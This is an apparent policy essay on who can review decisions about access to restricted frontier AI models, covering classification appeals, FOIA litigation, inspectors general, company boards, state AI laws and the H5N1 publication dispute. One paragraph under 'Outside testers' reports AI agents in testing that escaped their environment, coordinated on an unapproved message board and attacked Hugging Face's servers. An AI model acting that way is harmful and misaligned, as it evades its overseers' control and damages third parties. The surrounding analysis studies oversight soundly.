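Accountability is a separate test. Bovens (2007) stresses in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that an institution must answer to a particular forum, such as a parliament, court or auditor, for what it has already done. Consulting people beforehand therefore does not count as accountability.

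By this definition, Anthropic's progress reports on Glasswing were transparency rather than accountability, and its briefings for officials before the launch were consultation. Bovens counts bad publicity as a possible consequence, and journalists could ask awkward questions, but Anthropic did not have to answer them. The government's June letter did not create accountability either. Bovens distinguishes accountability from control, and an order to stop is control unless somebody also has to explain and justify what they did.

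The officials who sent the letter were more accountable than Anthropic had been, because a House committee could question the head of the export bureau and Congress can change his powers. But the committee could not judge the choice of partners against a framework that the public had not seen. Congress needs more information about officials' decisions, and a body outside Anthropic should have the power to question and sanction the company.

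| Objection | What it concerns | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people had no say | Who decides | A decider that they can influence or remove |
| The company profits from its decision | Who decides | A decider, or at least a reviewer, with no money at stake |
| Foreign states depend on American choices | Who decides | Agreements that neither the firm nor its government can end overnight |
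| A few companies gain unelected power | Who decides | Legal limits that the companies cannot lift themselves |
| Partners gain an advantage over rivals | How | The same published terms for competing firms |
| Officials may favour friends | How | A statute, published criteria and review by a court |
| Specialised software stays unprotected | Results | Wider access for people who know that software, and a count of repairs |

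Handing the decision to the government directly addresses only some of the objections about who decides. It replaces a company that profits from sales with a government that is itself a customer. It does not help foreign states, and it makes favouritism more dangerous.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it breaks

People who want the state to take over often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and parts of the comparison are sound. Neither a bomb design nor a model's parameters can be recalled once published. Both technologies also require physical inputs that governments can monitor. Bombs need uranium or plutonium, and frontier models need huge numbers of specialised chips. Just Security notes that a handful of firms, including Nvidia and TSMC, produce those chips, and argues that governments could require a licence for the largest training runs.

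The comparison between chips and nuclear material weakens once a model has been trained. Every new bomb needs its own supply of nuclear material, however many people have the design. Copying a model's parameters costs almost nothing, and running the copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Chips also become a less reliable barrier over time. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a given bomb design, but Ball expects the computing power needed to train a model with any given skill to fall sharply within 6 to 18 months, and he says this applies to Mythos too. A licensing threshold based on computing power would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year unless officials kept lowering it.

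The comparison fails most seriously over defence. Having the plans for a hydrogen bomb doesn't protect a town from one, so a government that keeps the plans secret doesn't make the town less safe. But a hospital can use Mythos to find a hole in its own records system and close it before an attacker finds it. The same model can serve as both the bomb and the shelter, which Altman's joke treated as separate products. Any company or government that withholds the model therefore also withholds a means of defence, and owes the people left without it a better explanation than governments had to give for keeping bomb designs secret.

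## Oversight from outside

An explanation is more useful if somebody can check it. Several kinds of reviewers can examine an American government secret, although many of them work for the President whose officials created it. Far fewer people can examine a company's decision to deny a hospital or researcher access to its model.

### Reviewers inside the executive branch

If the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) finds that an agency has classified something in violation of the President's order on classification, he can require the agency to declassify it (section 3.1 of the order, GovInfo). The agency can appeal to the President, and the information stays secret in the meantime. But the office is small. It made five on-site inspections in fiscal 2024, so most agencies did not get one that year.

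The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel handles declassification requests that agencies have refused or ignored. For example, a historian who wants papers on American involvement in Laos in 1961 can go to the panel if the agency refuses her request and then rejects her appeal. The National Security Council, the intelligence director's office, the National Archives and three departments (Defense, Justice and State) each have a member on the panel. The CIA also votes when its own information is at issue. The panel decides by majority, so no single department can block a release. An agency head who loses has 60 days to appeal to the President.

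The officials on the US government's classification appeals panel have often overruled their colleagues. The National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) counted 3,168 documents that the panel had decided since 1996. The panel released 998 in full and 1,367 in part, and upheld the agency's decision on the other 803, about a quarter. The sample is skewed, since people appeal when they expect to win. LLRX's *Unlocking History* found that a small group of researchers dominates the process, and three of them received decisions on 412 documents between 2015 and 2019.

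The panel's great weakness is that it is slow. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 without a decision and received 34 new ones, which left about 1,200 waiting. At that rate, the panel would need about 20 years to clear them even if nobody filed another appeal. The Laos papers were among those it released that year, in case 2014-030.

More than half of the pending cases exist because an agency missed its deadline, according to ISOO. The appeal rules that ISOO (2026) issued in August let the panel send such a case back, which gives an agency that ignored the original request for a year another year to answer it. That will shorten the panel's backlog, but the historian may wait longer. A more promising change requires agencies to rewrite their classification guides to match the panel's decisions, so one successful appeal could open similar files elsewhere. Unredacted's *Is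 ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) had praised the panel's fairness but criticized some agencies for barely changing their habits after losing.

Neither body can order an AI company or an official to admit a particular customer. They deal with whether information stays secret, so at best they could release a document explaining how officials chose customers. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which takes requests from Congress, can only make recommendations to the President.

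### Inspectors general and Congress

An inspector general can read an agency's secret files, interview its staff and report to Congress, but cannot reverse its decisions. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine whether the export bureau had good evidence for its June letter to Anthropic, and the NSA's could check how the agency sets the threshold for covered frontier models. Both inquiries would concern access decisions. No inspector general covers the White House offices that deal with the companies, so an investigator would have to use the other agencies' files to learn what those offices did.

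Inspectors general are also easier to remove than they once seemed. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' written notice the law requires. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that a judge found the firings illegal but refused to reinstate them. According to Legis1, she reasoned that the President could give notice and fire them again. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* lists immigration and border databases that the Homeland Security inspector general had lost access to or had never been allowed to open. Inspectors who expect to lose their jobs or their access have a reason to choose safer subjects.

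Congressional committees are harder for a President to get rid of. They can call officials to testify, issue subpoenas, cut budgets and write laws, and the two intelligence committees regularly see classified material. Since 1976 the Senate has also had a procedure, never used, for publishing a secret over the President's objection by a vote of the full chamber.

A member of Congress who learns something in a closed briefing usually cannot tell voters about it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned and angry" when they learned how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. He could not reveal the interpretation, and the public learned of it two years later from Edward Snowden. Secret rules on AI access could put members in the same position. According to the Center for American Progress, several senators have asked the administration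 in writing about the August framework, but officials take less risk by delaying a reply to a letter than by delaying a response to a subpoena.

### Records requests and the courts

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, it must release the parts of a document that are not exempt if it can separate them. If it refuses, the requester can sue. The government then usually produces a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record and the reason for withholding it.

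The agency must justify its secrecy. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), it can win without a trial if its sworn statements do so "with reasonably specific detail" and nothing in the record contradicts them. Judges can read the records privately, though on national security they tend to trust officials, within limits. The Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a ruling in which a judge said that deference "is not equivalent to acquiescence" and called the intelligence office's explanations little more than boilerplate.

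A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act gets documents released but does not undo the decision they describe. A security firm that sues for the list of trusted partners and wins gets the list but is not added to it. The Act does not apply to private companies, so nobody can use it to get Anthropic's file on a rejected applicant. Requests are also slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog reached a record in fiscal 2025, and that even a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average.

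### Protect Democracy's suit

On 7 August 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework for reviewing AI models, four days after an official confirmed that it was finished. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the organisation's page on the case, Allen (2026) says that frontier models should be rigorously tested but objects to officials choosing companies and customers in secret.

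A declaration from Protect Democracy (2026) notes that agencies have ten days to decide whether to speed up a records request. The group sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would be out of date within weeks, because officials apply the framework again to each new model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after the group sued.

In mid-September the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September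 agreement between the two sides.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what is in the index.

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity statute, privileged advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 pages | Privileged advice |
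| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security, the same statute, confidential business information |

The claim that the framework is exempt from disclosure on national security grounds looks vulnerable. The exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified, and in August a White House official told reporters that the framework was unclassified, though "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified it afterwards. The President's order allows them to classify a document even after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes personal responsibility for that document. A judge could ask who classified the framework and when, and why the office predicted "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that matches none of the order's three classification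 levels.

The government's privilege claim over the framework is also weak. The privilege mainly protects advice that officials give before a decision, so that they can speak frankly, and the finished framework is the decision. The government also invokes a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. But in 2013 a judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely and used as policy. Officials went further with the framework and presented it to companies. The draft order is much easier to defend as advice. It is also the only record the government cited on the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle.

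The government's best argument concerns the partners' names. It says it derived them from confidential customer lists that the companies submitted, and firms do often keep such lists private. This shows a drawback of sharing access decisions, because once the government holds a company's list, the company's commercial secrecy can also hide an official choice. A judge could still protect the names and release the framework. The office could very likely publish at least some of its seven pages of rules safely.

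Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November. The twelve weeks from request to refusal had produced an index but no rules. The index still gives the public more than it had in August, since it confirms that officials were sending companies lists of approved partners through mid-September. A historian cannot use the appeals panel to get a faster decision, because the order excludes information that is already the subject of a lawsuit.

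### Boards and trustees

Inside a company, the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up in 2023 to keep investors from having final authority. The trustees choose their own successors. They may not directly hold the company's stock, and they elect a majority of its board, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote. The trust's power has no end date, though the terms can be amended.

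If the trust's trustees thought the company was choosing Glasswing partners to please large customers, they could therefore elect directors who would replace the executives responsible. But replacing executives would be a drastic response to one bad refusal, and a hospital that was refused access has no right to appeal to the trustees. The trustees also don't regularly publish an account of how they judge access decisions.

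The hospital also cannot rely on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must weigh a public purpose against profit, but under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee with a more specific power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general said the committee would be able to require safeguards and halt a model's release. It can therefore reverse the company's largest decision about access, which is whether to release a model. The arrangement does not make the committee responsible for hearing from researchers whom the company has refused access.

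### Outside testers

Outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute depend on the company or a government to give them access. They can embarrass a developer but can't overrule its decisions.

Outside investigations can be fast. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The groups reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page report. Protect Democracy pointed out in its complaint that the public got both accounts within about six weeks of the incident, while the government's rules stayed secret.

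This was a review of an incident. Nobody has published a comparable study of whom the companies admit, although one would be easy to design. The MIT researchers who ordered disguised fragments of influenza DNA learned more about screening than they could have from the sellers' policies. Testers could examine AI programmes the same way, with the company's advance consent. They might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's surname or country of birth, along with a few from invented firms with forged credentials. The pairs would show whether the company unfairly excludes honest people, and the forged applications would show whether it admits dishonest ones.

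### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

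All three laws cover safety plans and incidents, and they affect access decisions only indirectly. If Anthropic wrongly refused a water company access to Mythos, and criminals then shut off the town's water through a flaw that Mythos would have found, the refusal itself would not be a reportable incident. But if a developer's framework says it will admit anyone who meets five listed conditions, California can enforce that promise. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview did not come from its written scaling policy, so state officials have no written rule to enforce. The laws may even discourage companies from writing such rules, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

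Legislators could fix this with a short amendment requiring each framework to state who may apply for access to restricted models, on what grounds the company refuses applicants, and how applicants can ask for a review. The Illinois auditors could then check a sample of refusals as part of their audits.

### The flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government had helped pay for the work and sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, outside experts who advise the government on research with dangerous uses.

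In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the main findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals held off publishing. Meanwhile, officials tried and failed to find a workable way to give the complete papers to public health scientists who needed them. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay.

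The board reversed its position at the end of March 2012, supporting publication of Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. By then the authors had explained their results more clearly, including that ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. Board members had also heard more about how the findings might help scientists spot dangerous mutations in wild birds, and had received a classified briefing. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

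One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the March meeting to get themselves out of a difficult situation. His concern about independence was reasonable, because the agency that had funded the research also ran the board. But the reversal is a good sign, because the reviewers looked at new evidence and publicly changed their advice within about three months. The episode also showed that reviewers need an option between publication and suppression. The board's recommendation of restricted access failed partly because no system existed for deciding who should have it. AI companies have built such systems, so a reviewer today could ask for a wider access list or a different filter instead of giving a simple yes or no.

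### Proposals for federal oversight

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month that, under the bill, outside evaluators would assess models without needing a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

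In June, the court requirement would have forced officials to put their evidence before a judge, and the public evidence about Fable 5 suggests they would have lost. But "imminent" and "catastrophic" together set a very high standard. A model that helped criminals rob a few small clinics every week would do serious harm without meeting it. The reported terms also cover when the government may block a model but do not settle who may use a restricted one.

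The Center for American Progress would let the President restrict a model temporarily. Whatever law he used, the restriction would be subject to mandatory disclosure, court review, and possibly a congressional override. It gives the example of an administration that, before an election, secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. Disclosure would expose that choice, and a court could stop it.

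A congressional override would be hard to build because, since *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, Congress has not been able to cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a measure that the President can veto, and if he does, it needs two-thirds of both chambers to enact the measure anyway. A restriction that expired after, say, 60 days unless Congress extended it would avoid this problem, because the President would need a law to keep the restriction in place.

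The Center sees two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. Any law that lets officials switch off a model needs the same safeguards, because the June letter showed that officials can already do this quickly, and they did not have to persuade anyone before or afterwards.

A narrower plan would repair the existing system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models as a third party. These centres already have secure buildings, work with the agencies concerned, and do not depend on AI companies for funding. Cleared agencies would still make the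 final decision. The government's standards institute would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

The published criteria are the more valuable half, because a regional hospital chain would learn from them what it has to prove. The research centres could catch technical mistakes, but they depend on the Pentagon for contracts and may hesitate to contradict it.

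Another idea is to give legal protection to companies that follow approved access rules. A company would submit its rules to an outside reviewer, including its grounds for refusal and its appeal process. If it followed them and kept records, a court would presume that it had acted reasonably when someone it admitted later misused the model. This would make granting access less risky for the company. At present, it may be blamed, and possibly sued, for admitting one criminal, while the hundred honest researchers it turned away have little recourse.

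Victims should be able to overturn the presumption, for instance by showing that the company ignored warnings about a user. Complete immunity would leave an attacked hospital to pay for damage caused by the company's carelessness. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides a precedent, since it shields companies that share information about threats. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, an administration official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without those protections. The protections expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. An expiry date in an access law would give Congress a regular chance to demand figures on refusals before renewing it.

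### The reviewers compared

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Sees secret evidence | Can reverse a decision | Speed | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOO | The Archivist, with the President's approval | Yes | Can order declassification, unless the President disagrees | No fixed limit | Annual report |
| Appeals panel | The departments and agencies that sit on it | Yes | Yes, unless the President disagrees | Often years | Its decisions and the documents it releases |
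| Inspectors general | The President or an agency head | Yes, in their own agency | No | Usually months | Reports, with secrets removed |
| Congressional committees | Each chamber | Often | Only through a new law | Days for a hearing, far longer for a law | Hearings and reports |
| Courts in records cases | The President, with the Senate | A judge may read it privately | Can order the release of records | Months or years | Rulings |
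| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | What the company shares | Indirectly, by electing directors | No fixed limit | No regular report on access |
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's board | Yes, the company's | Can halt a release | Before release | Little |
| Outside testers | The company or a government | What they are given | No | Weeks | Test results and investigations |
| State AI laws | State officials, with auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Incident reports | No, but states can seek fines | Reports due in 72 hours or 15 days | Mainly the companies' own safety plans |
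| H5N1 advisory board | The US health secretary | Yes | No, it gave advice | About three months to change its advice | Its recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Judges, appointed as now | The government's evidence | A judge must approve a block | Depends on the court | Court rulings |
| Center for American Progress plan | Courts and Congress | Depends on the law | Yes | Depends on the law | Compulsory disclosures |
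| Federation of American Scientists plan | The Pentagon | Yes | No, agencies decide | Adds some time | Criteria for trusted partners |

### Slowness, leaks and large firms

According to Protect Democracy, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the June letter. No court or panel could have reviewed the order in that time, but in a true emergency the review can come afterwards. American surveillance law already allows this. The Attorney General can approve emergency wiretaps of suspected foreign agents at once, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI could let a restriction take effect immediately and lapse after 14 days unless a judge who had seen the evidence extended it. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this rule officials would have had to justify them to a judge or let them lapse.

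Leaks are a more serious worry for some evidence than for other evidence. Every extra person who can read about an unrepaired flaw in a power grid is another target for spies. But a reviewer checking whether a company chose its users fairly needs the applications, the reasons for the decisions and the dates, and rarely needs an exploit. Reviewers who do need dangerous material can read it on the company's premises and take nothing away. The members of the H5N1 board had the full flu papers for months, and the methods stayed out of print until the journals published them. People who already have access are also a risk, since the reported break-in to Mythos Preview came through a contractor's account.

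Large firms can absorb the cost of oversight more easily than small ones. Anthropic can hire a team to prepare for an audit, while a start-up with 30 employees might have to take engineers off their work. New York addresses this by exempting small developers through a revenue threshold. That is reasonable while only rich companies can train the most dangerous models, but it will become less so as training gets cheaper. Legal protection could also favor large companies if only they could afford to have their access rules approved. The reviewer should therefore publish a standard set of rules that any developer can adopt without paying for its own approval. Small customers would also benefit, because they could send the same application to every company that uses those rules.
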